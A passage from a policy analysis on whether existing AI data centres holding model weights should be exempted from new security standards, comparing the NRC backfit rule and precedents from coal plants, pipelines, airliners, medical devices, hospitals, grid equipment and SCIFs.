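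2. The NRC checks for exceptions. It can skip the cost test if the plant needs the change to comply with its licence, the NRC's rules or its own written commitments. The same applies if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or if the NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate.
3. If no exception applies, the NRC analyses the change. It considers the risk to the public, the price of installation, downtime, added complexity, and whether the plant's age or design makes the change less practical, among other factors.
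4. The NRC may then require the change only if it brings a substantial increase in overall protection, and if the direct and indirect costs at that plant are justified.

When a plant needs a change for adequate protection, the NRC must require it whatever the cost. The owner can usually choose how to comply. If the NRC has to prescribe a method, it may consider cost, provided the method achieves the required protection.

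The rule is much stricter on existing plants than grandfathering would be. NRC guidelines describe backfitting as an inherent part of regulation, and later NRC guidance lists security issues among the reasons for it. But outside the exceptions, the burden of proving whether a change is worthwhile falls on the regulator rather than the owner.

#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The text in force in July 2026 dated from July 2024, but the NRC was rewriting its regulations. According to the NRC, a May 2025 executive order gave it 18 months to finish a "wholesale revision". The order also called for stringent thresholds for changes to reactor designs. In July 2026, the NRC proposed new thresholds for changes that it initiates under two other parts of its regulations, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains.

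In September, the NRC proposed further changes, including to how it sets new requirements for existing facilities, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). If it adopts them, the test described here may change, but an AI regulator could still borrow the older version.

### Applying the test to weight security

Suppose an AI regulator applies the same test to the old site in the earlier example. Quick controls cut the yearly chance of theft there from 10% to 4%, and a rebuilt hall then cuts it to 1%. The quick controls cost $10 million, and the hall costs $150 million, not counting any lost computing time. These figures are invented, and the table is based on each measure lasting five years.

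| Requirement | Cost, including idle chips | Chance of theft over five years | Harm from a theft that would justify the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick controls | $10 million | Falls from 41.0% to 18.5% | $44 million |
| Rebuilt hall, in five sections of 10 days | $210 million | Falls from 18.5% to 4.9% | $1.5 billion |
| Rebuilt hall, whole site stopped for 30 days | $330 million | Falls from 18.5% to 4.9% | $2.4 billion |

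The quick controls would be worth their cost under almost any assumption about harm. The hall is harder to justify, partly because the quick controls have already removed much of the risk.

A regulator could make the hall look better by combining both measures in one requirement. The package would cost $220 million if the owner works in sections, and it would be worthwhile if a theft would do more than about $610 million of harm. Most of the benefit would come from the cheap controls, although the hall would account for $210 million of the cost. Judging the two separately is fairer to the owner and shows the regulator what the hall would add for that money.

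This arithmetic is irrelevant if one of the exceptions applies. The regulator must require protection against state theft, at the owner's expense, if it is part of the minimum, but has to show that the hall is worth the money if the protection improves on an already adequate level. The decision for the same site could therefore be reversed by how the regulator defines "adequate", a word the EU AI Act also uses without defining it.

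The exception for written commitments would let the regulator enforce a developer's promise at an old site without a cost test, for example a promise to protect a model against criminal groups. Anthropic's May 2025 promise did not cover state programmes targeting the company. For promises like that, the other parts of the test would decide whether the site must protect against those attackers. Developers might also respond to the exception by promising less.

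### The case for a minimum

People who want protection against state attackers to be a minimum requirement can argue that most of the harm from a theft may fall on outsiders, so an owner's construction costs are a weak reason to leave them exposed. They can also argue that the cost test favours the side without the burden of proof. The regulator would need evidence about attacks that victims and governments usually keep secret, while the owner could say the evidence is too weak.

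The lack of confirmed thefts doesn't help much in estimating the risk. Suppose large sites have held leading models for a combined 100 site-years without a confirmed theft. The true rate could still be as high as about 3% per site per year at the 95% confidence level, and higher if some thefts went unnoticed. If a theft would cause $10 billion of harm, the expected yearly loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $300 million per site.

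The size of the harm is just as uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a theft would do $200 million of harm and a 10% chance that it would do $20 billion. The average is about $2.2 billion, which justifies the hall if the owner works in sections. If the chance of the larger loss is 5%, the average falls to about $1.2 billion, which is too little to justify the hall. Nobody can measure the difference between 5% and 10% for such an event, so the result would depend mostly on the analyst's judgement.

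A theft is also permanent, while an owner who waits can usually upgrade later, so there is reason to act before the evidence is complete. That reason is stronger for quick controls than for a new hall, because money spent on construction is also hard to recover. If better chips later make the building's security less important, the owner can't get the $150 million back.

### The case for an improvement

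The opposing argument is that a security minimum may be impossible to meet. If Nevo is right that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI and still stop a top-priority state operation, no site that uses its models fully could meet a minimum that requires stopping such an operation. A regulator following the nuclear rule could not excuse the shortfall, because it must always require whatever is needed for adequate protection.

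A minimum without a cost test also has no obvious stopping point. If 100 decibels of shielding is adequate this year, a better-equipped attacker may make 110 decibels necessary next year. The regulator could raise the minimum each time without showing that the money would do more good spent on shielding than on staff vetting or at another site. With a cost test, the regulator would at least have to state what each requirement is supposed to achieve.

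Supporters of a minimum can reply that "adequate" has never meant perfect. The regulator could set the minimum at a level some sites already reach, and apply the cost test to anything stricter. It could also set a higher minimum for more dangerous models. A minimum can change with the threat, as it did when the NRC raised its security requirements for reactors already in operation after the attacks of September 2001.

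A minimum is also less harsh for AI sites than for reactors, because an owner can meet it by giving up the covered weights and switching the data hall to other work, while a reactor can't produce power without its fuel. In the earlier example, switching would cost the owner $300 million over five years, so the owner would switch if the upgrade cost $330 million but would upgrade if it cost $210 million.

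If the regulator uses a cost test, it could divide the burden of proof according to who has the information. The owner knows the construction quotes, the date of the next chip replacement and what each idle day would cost. Intelligence agencies know more about the attackers. The regulator could require the owner to document the costs, and assume the highest plausible harm if the owner doesn't. It could also publish as much of its reasoning about the threat as secrecy allows.

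## What exemptions for existing plants did in other sectors

Nobody has tried a strict weight-security standard that exempts existing sites, so the best evidence on such exemptions comes from other industries. US law has held older power stations, gas pipelines, nuclear reactors, airliners and medical devices to weaker rules than new ones. Researchers have studied the power stations most closely.

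### Coal-fired power stations

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited how much sulphur dioxide a large new coal boiler could emit. In 1977, Congress added a stricter permit system called New Source Review. New boilers had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their fuel would otherwise produce, so in practice they needed a scrubber to clean the exhaust gas. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners modified them.

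Supporters of the exemption argued that a sudden change would upset existing owners' expectations and discourage investment (Hsu, 2006). They also thought it much more efficient to install the equipment while building a plant than to add it later. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the price of a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler at $25 million to $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run.

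Legislators expected existing coal plants to close on their own. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that they assumed a boiler would last about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker thought that most of the 200 coal-fired plants then more than 20 years old would close within five to 20 years. But over 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018.

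*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) adds a political explanation for exempting existing plants. Their owners can organise against a costly retrofit, while the future owners of unbuilt plants can't. Existing owners may even want strict rules for new plants, because such rules keep competitors out. Companies with no plans to expand gain the most. The leading AI companies are all expanding, so they have less reason to ask for a strict standard for new sites, which would apply to most of their future capacity.

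#### How an exemption keeps old plants open

Stavins models when owners replace a machine. Maintenance costs rise as the machine ages, and the owner scraps it when annual maintenance costs reach the machine's annual earnings. In a competitive industry, the price of the product settles where a new machine just pays for itself. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, the product's price has to rise before anyone will buy one. Old machines then earn more too, so their owners keep them longer.

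A simplified version of the model gives a formula. Ignore interest, and suppose that maintenance starts at zero and rises by c dollars every year. An owner who scraps the machine after T years must be earning cT a year from it, since that is what maintenance costs by then. Total earnings are cT², maintenance takes half of that, and the other half has to cover the purchase price, M. So:

T = √(2M / c)

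Suppose a plant costs $400 million and its annual maintenance cost rises by $2 million every year. Owners keep it for 20 years. If a new rule adds $176 million to the price of a new plant, they keep an exempt existing plant for 24 years.

Exempting existing plants from stricter standards can raise total pollution for a while if new plants would have been much cleaner than old ones anyway. Howard Gruenspecht estimated in a 1982 study, cited by Stavins, that stricter US standards for new cars cut sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Drivers kept their old cars longer, and carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but lower after six years.

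#### What the studies found

Early studies of power stations had more consistent findings on the age of plants than on pollution. One study that Stavins reviews found that regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Another found that owners used their old plants more because scrubbers made new ones more expensive to operate.

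*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the boiler study, has the newest estimates. It found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The table shows what the two retirement rates would mean if they stayed constant. It is only a rough guide, because boilers retire more often as they age.

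| Years since the start | Boilers still running if 4% retire each year | Boilers still running if 1.6% retire each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 85% |
| 20 | 44% | 72% |
| 30 | 29% | 62% |
| 40 | 20% | 52% |

The harm is harder to estimate. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year, but in their 2022 draft they estimated $65 billion for 1998, the year in which ending the exemption would have prevented the most emissions. They found in both versions that exempt boilers retired later and ran longer, so we can be much more confident of that than of any dollar figure.

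The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, an OECD working paper, covers coal-fired units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. According to Bialek and colleagues' summary of the paper, power stations retired later where the rules for new and old plants differed more.

These studies can't show what Congress would have passed without the exemption. If the realistic alternative was a weaker law for everyone, the exemption may have been the better choice, even though Bruce Huber calls the treatment of coal plants the most notorious case of over-generous relief.

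#### Disputes over what counts as a modification

New Source Review applies to an existing plant once its owner makes a major change that increases emissions. Routine maintenance is exempt, but the boundary between maintenance and improvement has been unclear for decades. Even an efficiency upgrade can trigger the rule. A plant that uses less fuel per unit of electricity is cheaper to run, so its owner may run it for more hours and emit more in total.

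*Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) reports that EPA sued the owners of 46 plants in 1999, alleging that they had passed off major life-extension projects as routine work. Critics thought EPA had changed the rules. In *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform*, Gattuso (2002) complained that since 1996 the agency had applied an extreme reading of the law to minor changes, including some that made plants safer or more efficient.

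The Bush administration began widening the exemption in 2002. Nash and Revesz accept that this encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it also discouraged modernisation that owners would otherwise have carried out. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *New Source Review Rule Change Harms EPA's Ability to Enforce* (2004) concluded that the change made it harder for the agency to enforce the rules against coal-fired utilities. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy*. Rabinowitsh's *Bringing New Source Review Back* describes the case as making the court an arbiter of clean air policy.

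Legal Planet's *EPA's Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms* (2019) criticised a proposal to let coal plants make efficiency upgrades without the usual review. It cited EPA data showing that 22% of coal-fired plants still had no controls for sulphur emissions more than 40 years after the 1977 law.

Strict enforcement also had drawbacks. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal-fired plants, found that owners spent less on improving the plants most likely to lose their exemption, with no discernible effect on emissions. An upgrade trigger for AI sites carries the same risk, which lawmakers could reduce by excluding work done only to improve security.

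A security standard would also have to define when construction begins. In May 2026, EPA proposed letting developers build foundations and building shells before they have a New Source Review permit, partly to speed up data centre construction, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers and Air Quality*. Developers would bear the risk of having to alter or remove the work later. That may be reasonable for air pollution, most of which comes from equipment installed afterwards. Under a security standard, the shell is one of the hardest parts to correct, so developers should need approval before they start building it.

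#### How later laws covered the old plants

In 1990 Congress brought the old boilers under the Acid Rain Program, which capped total sulphur dioxide emissions and required power companies to hold a permit for every ton they emitted. The program covered the largest boilers first and later all those above 25 megawatts. An old plant could keep running without a scrubber, but its owner had to buy permits or use up ones it could have sold.

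Owners of existing plants received some permits free, based on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. They kept receiving them even if they closed the plant, so the free permits probably gave them no reason to keep it open. A government could similarly compensate the owner of an old AI hall with a fixed payment that the owner keeps after removing the weights, whereas an exemption has value only while the weights stay.

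A rule that covers existing plants can also be repealed. EPA's 2024 carbon standards applied to existing coal plants as well as new gas plants. On 14 September 2026, EPA (2026) finalised the repeal of most of these standards, including those for existing plants and for coal plants undergoing large modifications. It argued that the timelines were unrealistic and that many plants would have had to close early. A company that had spent heavily to comply early would have done worse than one that waited.

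### Gas pipelines

A gas pipeline's maximum operating pressure depends partly on a hydrostatic test, in which the pipe must withstand 125% of the intended maximum. US safety rules let pipelines already in service skip this test. Hart Energy's *Urgent Safety Regulations* explains that their operators only had to document the highest pressure the line had reached in the five years before 1 July 1970, and could keep that pressure as the limit.

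There was a practical case for the exemption, because the operator has to shut a line down to test it, and if the pipe fails, customers may wait a long time for their gas. But the exemption gave up the safety margin. To run at 400 pounds per square inch, a line that needs a test must first withstand 500, while an exempt line only has to have reached 400 at some time in those five years.

On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch natural gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) ruptured in a residential part of San Bruno, California. PG&E had installed the pipe in 1956. The explosion killed eight people and destroyed dozens of homes, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Agency Calls for Gas Pipeline Safety Reforms* (2011). The rupture left a crater about 72 feet long, according to *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), a report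 by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

The pipe had been defective since it was installed, and PG&E's inspection programme had failed to find the fault. The NTSB named the federal and Californian exemptions from pressure testing as contributing causes, because a test would probably have revealed the defect. This is unusually direct evidence against an exemption, because investigators could examine the broken pipe. Economists studying power stations had to estimate what would have happened without an exemption.

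PG&E's records also wrongly listed the ruptured segment as seamless pipe. The NTSB found that it included short pieces with welded seams of several types, which may have been weaker. A company with inaccurate records can't calculate a safe pressure from them, and it may not know that it needs to test. The owner of an old AI site would have a similar problem if its register of weights left out a backup.

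The NTSB found no safety justification for the exemption, which was then about 40 years old. It asked the federal pipeline regulator to remove the exemption and to require a pressure test of every gas transmission line built before 1970, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. The test was to include a brief spike to a higher pressure. Congress was already considering a bill that would have required operators to verify the safe pressure of many older lines, and the regulator had taken the first step towards a new rule.

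Some owners of AI sites might similarly cite years without a known theft. That record would be weaker evidence than the pipeline operators' records, because a pipe that reached 400 pounds per square inch had at least withstood that pressure.

### Security rules for new reactors and airliners

Coal smoke and bad welds are not deliberate. Two other US rules deal with attackers, and both bind only new equipment.

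#### Aircraft striking a reactor

The NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) requires companies that apply to build a new reactor to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit it. They must use realistic analyses and add design features where needed to show that, with less reliance on operators, the core would stay cooled or the containment building would stay intact, and the spent fuel would remain safe.

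Existing reactors did not have to be redesigned, but in February 2002 the NRC ordered all of them to prepare for large fires and explosions from any cause, including aircraft impacts worse than their designs allowed for. A further rule in March 2007 required both existing and new reactors to defend against a more realistic threat. New plants therefore have to build in part of the protection, while existing plants depend more on what their staff can do after an impact.

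That division would work less well for weights. Reactor staff may still be able to cool the core after a crash and prevent most of the harm, but a theft of weights cannot be undone, so a substitute control at an old AI site has to prevent the theft.

The 2009 rule could expire after 18 years. In 2026, the NRC gave it a conditional expiry date in response to an executive order on energy regulation, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026). Avi-Go's *NRC Sets April 2027 Sunset Date for Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* gives the date as 8 April 2027. The agency had withdrawn an earlier version of the change after critical public comments. Because the rule applies to new plants, it protects people only as fast as companies build them.

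#### A second barrier in the cockpit

Pilots sometimes have to open the cockpit door during a flight. A 2023 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule requires new passenger airliners to have a second barrier, which the crew must close and lock whenever the door is open. The barrier only has to delay an attacker until someone can shut the door. Congress ordered the rule in 2018, and the FAA applied it only to aircraft made at least two years after the rule took effect.

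Older airliners don't have to have the second barrier. They rely on the reinforced cockpit doors that regulators required after the September 2001 hijackings, and those doors give no protection while open. The Air Line Pilots Association wants the FAA to require barriers across the existing fleet, according to Airways.

The cost of the barrier is a poor reason to exempt older aircraft. The FAA estimates it at $35,000 per aircraft, including installation. At that price, fitting 5,000 older airliners would cost $175 million, before training and lost flying time. Retrofitting could well cost more than factory installation, but probably not enough to make the total large for the industry.

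Even the rule for new aircraft was delayed. In July 2025, the FAA postponed compliance by a year, to August 2026. Airlines had asked for a two-year delay because the FAA had not yet certified any barrier and there were no approved manuals or training programmes, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In February 2026, the regional carrier Horizon Air asked for another 12 months. It said the galley layout of its Embraer E175s ruled out the certified barrier design, according to Air Data News' *Horizon Air seeks deadline extension for cockpit barrier rule*. The FAA has granted some limited exemptions but refused one for the Embraer 170 and 175.

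The delays show that new equipment isn't necessarily ready to meet a standard. An aircraft built in 2026 may have a cabin layout designed many years earlier. A new data hall can have the same problem if its owner copies an old design.

If airliners stay in service for 25 years, some exempt ones will still be flying without a second barrier in 2051, half a century after the hijackings.

### Medical devices

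In December 2022, Congress passed cyber security requirements for medical devices whose software could be open to attack. Manufacturers must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device meets them when they apply for permission to sell it. The requirements took effect on 29 March 2023 and do not apply to applications made before then (FDA, 2023). For the first six months, the FDA generally did not reject applications only because the cyber security information was missing.

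If a manufacturer changes an older device in a way that needs a new FDA review, the law's requirements apply to that application, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. As with power stations, some manufacturers may avoid a useful change because it would bring the device under the stricter rules.

The exemption for existing devices applies to the authorised design rather than the individual machine. If the FDA authorised an infusion pump in 2020, the manufacturer can still build and sell new units in 2026 under that authorisation, provided it has made no change that needs a new review. A hospital could therefore buy a new device that has never had to meet the 2023 requirements. An AI rule that exempted approved data centre designs would have the same weakness, because a company could keep building copies.

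The requirements are not retroactive, as HealthITSecurity points out, so they don't apply to devices already in hospitals, which may stay in use for years. A hospital can put an old device on a separate network or limit who can connect to it, but it usually can't rewrite the manufacturer's software. The hospital and its patients bear much of the risk, while the manufacturer decides whether to make a change that would bring the device under the law. Responsibility is divided in a similar way at rented AI sites when the landlord controls the building and the developer owns the weights.

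### How far AI sites resemble these cases

#### Speed of replacement

Stavins expects age-based rules to do the most damage where equipment lasts a long time and newer versions are much cleaner. An AI site partly fits both conditions. Its chips wear out or become outdated within several years, but its building and location can stay in use for decades. Newer chips also tend to have better security features. An exemption tied to the chips would therefore phase out fairly quickly as they are replaced, while one tied to the building could last as long as the exemption for coal plants.

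How long an exemption keeps old sites open also depends on the cost of the standard. In the earlier invented example, building stronger protection into a new site cost $50 million, or about 1.4% of the price of a $3.6 billion building. By the formula above, that increase would extend the life of an exempt building from 20 years to 20 years and two months. Construction costs alone would therefore give owners very little reason to keep old buildings open. In this respect, the evidence from coal plants probably makes an exemption for AI sites look worse than it would be.

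Delays in approving new sites could give developers a much stronger reason to use exempt halls. Between 2002 and 2014, permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days. If AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would grow by a factor of about 3.5 during a wait that long. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by approving new sites quickly.

The rules for daily work could also push developers towards exempt halls, just as the cost of running scrubbers led power companies to use their old plants more. If researchers at a new site need a second person's approval to copy weights and can't code interactively near them, they may prefer to run their experiments in an old hall. That hall would then hold newer and more sensitive models than expected for its age. Applying the same working rules at every site would remove the old hall's advantage without any construction.

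#### A deliberate attacker

Pollution adds up across plants, so a large cut at one can make up for a small increase at another. This is why a cap with tradable permits worked for sulphur dioxide, and why Stavins suggests replacing age-based rules with caps. A similar scheme would not work for model weights, because a thief needs only one copy and can go after the least protected. Tradable security permits would let owners leave some sites weakly protected, and attackers look for such sites.

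Thefts are also harder to learn from than accidents. When a pipeline fails because of its age, investigators can examine the pipe and look for the same defect elsewhere. A theft of weights from an exempt site might never become public, so the exemption could stay in place for lack of evidence against it.

The rules for reactors and airliners are the closest comparison because they deal with deliberate attacks. In both cases, regulators strengthened protection for existing equipment before they set extra requirements for new designs. Lawmakers who followed that example for AI would first apply the controls that can be added quickly to old sites, and would exempt those sites only from requirements for built-in features.

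#### Portability of weights

Reactors, coal boilers and gas pipelines are useless without their fuel, but a data hall can do other work once the covered weights are removed. Regulators therefore have less reason to exempt an old AI site than an old power station, provided the weights can be moved to another site.

Portability can also make an exemption more dangerous. An old coal boiler's emissions are limited by its size, and an old pipeline still carries the same gas, but developers keep loading more capable models into the same data hall. Legislators in 1977 could estimate what they were exempting, even if they were wrong about how long the exemption would last, but lawmakers who exempt a data hall can't make that estimate unless they also limit which models the hall may hold.

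## What retrofit deadlines achieved in other sectors

Exemptions kept old power stations and pipelines in service for decades. Governments have instead set deadlines for upgrades in several fields, with very uneven results. US airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors to about 5,800 aircraft within 19 months of the September 2001 hijackings. California's hospitals are still working towards standards that go back to a 1994 law.

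### Reinforced cockpit doors

Airlines strengthened their cockpit doors in two stages. In the first, from October 2001, the FAA temporarily relaxed some of its standards so that airlines could reinforce their existing doors. The major US airlines did this on 4,000 aircraft in 32 days, according to FreightWaves, which describes the work as voluntary. Business Travel News' *FAA Pushes For Bulletproof Cockpit Door Deadline* reports instead that the FAA ordered airlines to fit temporary bars by the end of 2001, and that all US airlines complied.

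The relaxed standards probably explain much of this speed. An airline normally needs approved engineering data before it makes a major change to an aircraft, but FAA's *Flightcrew Compartment Access and Door Designs* (2002) let airlines return modified aircraft to service without that data. It also let suppliers make the parts without the usual FAA approval. In return, each airline had to send the FAA a schedule by 22 April 2002 for bringing its aircraft back into line with the normal rules by the time the relaxed ones expired. A regulator of AI sites could similarly let owners install a temporary control before anyone certifies it if they commit to a date for the permanent one.

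Congress required the FAA to issue the rule on permanent doors without first asking for public comments (FAA, 2002). The FAA published it on 15 January 2002 and gave airlines until 9 April 2003, a little under 15 months, to install doors that could resist intruders, gunfire and grenade fragments.

Many people in the industry thought the deadline unrealistic. The aviation journalist Karen Walker reported that manufacturers still had to get many of the doors certified, and that the FAA admitted the design problem was harder than expected. If the air pressure suddenly drops on one side of a cockpit door, air has to get through quickly or the difference in pressure can damage the aircraft. This is harder to achieve with a door that keeps out attackers. According to Business Travel News, the FAA's acting head said that "many" aircraft models still had no approved door.

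The FAA refused to extend the deadline for passenger airlines. Aviation Week's *No Dice* reports that it turned down requests from American Airlines and AirTran. American had asked for three more months for 15 of its 34 Airbus A300s, and blamed poor support from Airbus. At the deadline, the FAA claimed full compliance, with new doors on 5,800 aircraft in the United States and 10,000 worldwide, according to Flight International. Foreign airlines also had to fit the doors if they flew to the United States. Breaking Travel News' *Airlines Meet FAA's Door Deadline* reports that FAA inspectors checked foreign aircraft at random and could restrict the flights of airlines that had not complied.

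The claim of full compliance needs some qualification. On the day of the deadline, FAA's *Flightcrew Compartment Access and Door Designs* (2003) again authorised temporary departures from the design standards for modified doors. Three months after the original deadline, FAA's *Flightdeck Security on Large Cargo Airplanes* (2003) allowed cargo airlines to adopt approved security procedures instead of fitting a door, and moved their deadline to 1 October 2003.

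The doors also cost much more than the FAA had predicted. Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates* puts the official estimate at $12,000 to $17,000 per door, including installation, and says that airlines could do the work during routine maintenance. Flight International reports that airlines paid $23,000 to $55,000, depending on the aircraft, which is roughly two to three times the estimate. At those prices, 5,800 doors would cost $133 million to $319 million.

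The second cockpit barrier described earlier is in the same price range as the reinforced doors, at an estimated $35,000, but the FAA requires it only on new aircraft. Cost therefore doesn't explain why regulators required the doors on the whole fleet but exempted existing aircraft from the barrier. The door requirement came soon after an attack, and Congress treated it as urgent.

### Security orders and cyber milestones at reactors

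The NRC began ordering existing reactors to strengthen their security in February 2002. *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned many of those orders into general rules. The new requirements took effect on 26 May 2009 and gave operating plants until 31 March 2010, about ten months, to comply. Plants had already done much of the work because they had been following the orders for years.

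The NRC also added requirements that were not in the orders, based on what it had learned from implementing them, from inspections, and from exercises in which a mock attack force tests a plant's guards. An AI regulator could likewise start with instructions to the few sites that hold the most capable models, then write the general standard once it knows which measures cause problems. Owners of other sites would wait longer for a clear rule, but the rule would probably be better.

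Cyber security took longer. In March 2009, the NRC issued a separate rule on protecting digital systems at power reactors. Dates for full implementation varied widely because plants differed in their equipment and operations. NRC staff and the industry therefore worked out seven interim milestones, which every plant committed to meet by 31 December 2012, according to the NRC. Full implementation became an eighth milestone, with a site-specific date.

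The early milestones started with simple steps, such as setting up a team to assess the plant's cyber security. *Cyber Security Program for Facilities regulated by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes the rest of the early work as blocking the main routes of attack and protecting the highest-risk digital equipment. Plants then had until December 2017 to apply controls to all their critical digital equipment.

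| Stage | Deadline | Time since the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seven interim milestones | December 2012 | 3 years 9 months |
| All critical digital equipment | December 2017 | 8 years 9 months |
| End of planned inspections | 2020 | About 11 years |

Booz Allen's *A 7-step checklist for nuclear cybersecurity readiness*, a consultancy's guide for the 61 plants then operating, reports that inspectors planned to start checking full implementation in mid-2017 and continue into 2020. A plant that finished on time could therefore wait up to three years for confirmation. The dates show what plants had promised, which is weaker evidence than the FAA's count of finished doors.

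Of the six cases, this is the most like a staged upgrade of an AI site. Reactors kept running, every plant did the most urgent work by a common date, and harder work could follow a local timetable. But the pace was very slow by AI standards. The staged upgrade in the earlier hypothetical example allowed six months for quick controls and three years for the full standard. On the reactors' timetable, an owner might replace all the chips at a site before the final deadline, and the weights stored there at the start would be long out of date.

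### California's hospital buildings

A 1994 California law requires hospitals to make their buildings safe in an earthquake. One standard requires the building to stay standing, to save lives. A stricter one requires that the hospital can keep treating patients afterwards.

The state has repeatedly extended the deadlines. The buildings in the weakest category had until 1 January 2020 when, in 2018, the legislature let their owners apply for still more time, according to *Changes to Seismic Safety Law* by HCAI, the state department that oversees hospital construction. The California Hospital Association's *2030 Seismic Requirements* says that all hospitals will have met the life-safety standard by mid-2026, 32 years after the law.

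California hospitals have until 1 January 2030 to meet the stricter seismic standard, and a building that misses the date has to stop providing acute care. Building Design+Construction's *Calif. governor signs limited extension to hospital seismic retrofit mandate* cites a count of 674 buildings at 251 hospitals that fall short. Those hospitals make up about 61% of the state's 410.

In 2024, the hospital association backed a bill that would have let any hospital apply for up to five more years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions* reports. He instead signed a law that lets small, rural, district and financially distressed hospitals ask HCAI for up to three more years, according to Assemblymember Wood's office (2024). The deadline therefore remains 2030 for most hospitals and could be as late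 as 2033 for those that qualify.

Many hospitals say they lack the money. The state offers grants and technical help to some small and rural ones, but the rest have to pay for very large building projects themselves. The penalty, closing the building, is also hard to carry out, because it protects patients from a future earthquake but takes away their care immediately. If 251 hospitals were all late, the state could hardly close so many buildings on the same day. Owners know this and can reasonably expect an extension if they delay, so a hospital that borrowed early to meet the deadline gains nothing by it.

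A narrow extension deals with part of that problem, because a wealthy city hospital can't claim to be small or distressed. Publishing the decisions also helps, and the state already lists extensions in HCAI's *Seismic Deadline Extensions Granted for California Hospitals*. The California Legislature's vetoed bill, *CA SB1432*, would also have required HCAI to notify local officials of each decision.

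An AI regulator would have to be more careful with such a list. Publishing which hospitals are behind on retrofits does not make an earthquake more likely to hit them. But a list of AI sites with extra time to comply would help thieves as much as the inventory of weights described earlier, so the regulator should publish only the number of extensions and the reasons for them.

### Exceptions for old grid equipment

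Some old equipment can't meet a new requirement by any deadline. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes security standards for the electricity grid, therefore applies some of its cyber security rules only "where technically feasible". A utility whose equipment can't comply can apply for an exception through a reporting and approval process.

In a hypothetical case, an old substation controller has too little memory to log who uses it. The utility could ask to be excused from the logging rule and record traffic to the controller on a separate machine. The controller would stay in service, and someone outside the company would know that it doesn't meet the rule.

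NERC now wants to replace this system. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that the old standards assumed separate physical devices, while utilities increasingly run several simulated computers on one machine. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) reports that, while updating the standards to allow for this, NERC also proposed to replace "technical feasibility" with "per system capability" in nine requirements and add the new phrase to six more. A utility would then decide for itself that its equipment could not comply, without needing approval. It would still have to document the limitation and demonstrate it when NERC checked compliance.

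The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve NERC's standards. In 2025 it objected that companies could excuse themselves without reporting that they had done so, which would reduce transparency and FERC's oversight, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025). NERC thought the existing process was an administrative burden.

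FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (March 2026) approved 11 revised standards. In the order, FERC insists on oversight, consistency and "alternative mitigation" whenever a utility uses the new exception. The standards take effect on 1 April 2028, almost four years after NERC first submitted them.

AI regulators will face the same choice between approving each exception and letting owners declare their own. A regulator can easily check some claims, such as that a chip has no encrypted links, against the manufacturer's specifications. It is much harder to judge from a document whether a hall has no space for a double entry door, or whether a training run can't tolerate a slower network. What US agencies reported about their data centres differed from what GAO found, which suggests that someone should inspect the site to check claims like these.

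An exception of this kind can continue indefinitely. This is a minor problem for a controller that does one job for 30 years, because the risk it poses changes fairly slowly. At an AI site, the exception should end when the owner changes the machine or the model, or it will become a full exemption.

### Rooms for classified intelligence

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) is the closest match for AI sites because the SL5 draft bases its secure rooms on it. The directive covers sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where US agencies and their contractors handle especially sensitive intelligence.

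The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) let SCIFs that were already accredited in May 2010 continue under the requirements that applied when they were last accredited. When a SCIF came up for re-accreditation, it had to meet the current requirements or get a waiver.

ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) let old rooms keep their old alarm systems until re-accreditation. Rooms under construction or renovation when the directive took effect got no exemption, so nobody could gain one by starting construction early. Rooms that had lost their accreditation less than a year before could regain it once on the old terms if they had stayed under continuous control.

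The same standard made waivers possible but unattractive. When a room could not meet a requirement, the request had to include:

- the requirement in question, and why substitute measures were not enough
- the risk that would remain
- the procedures that would reduce it
- the date by which the room was expected to comply

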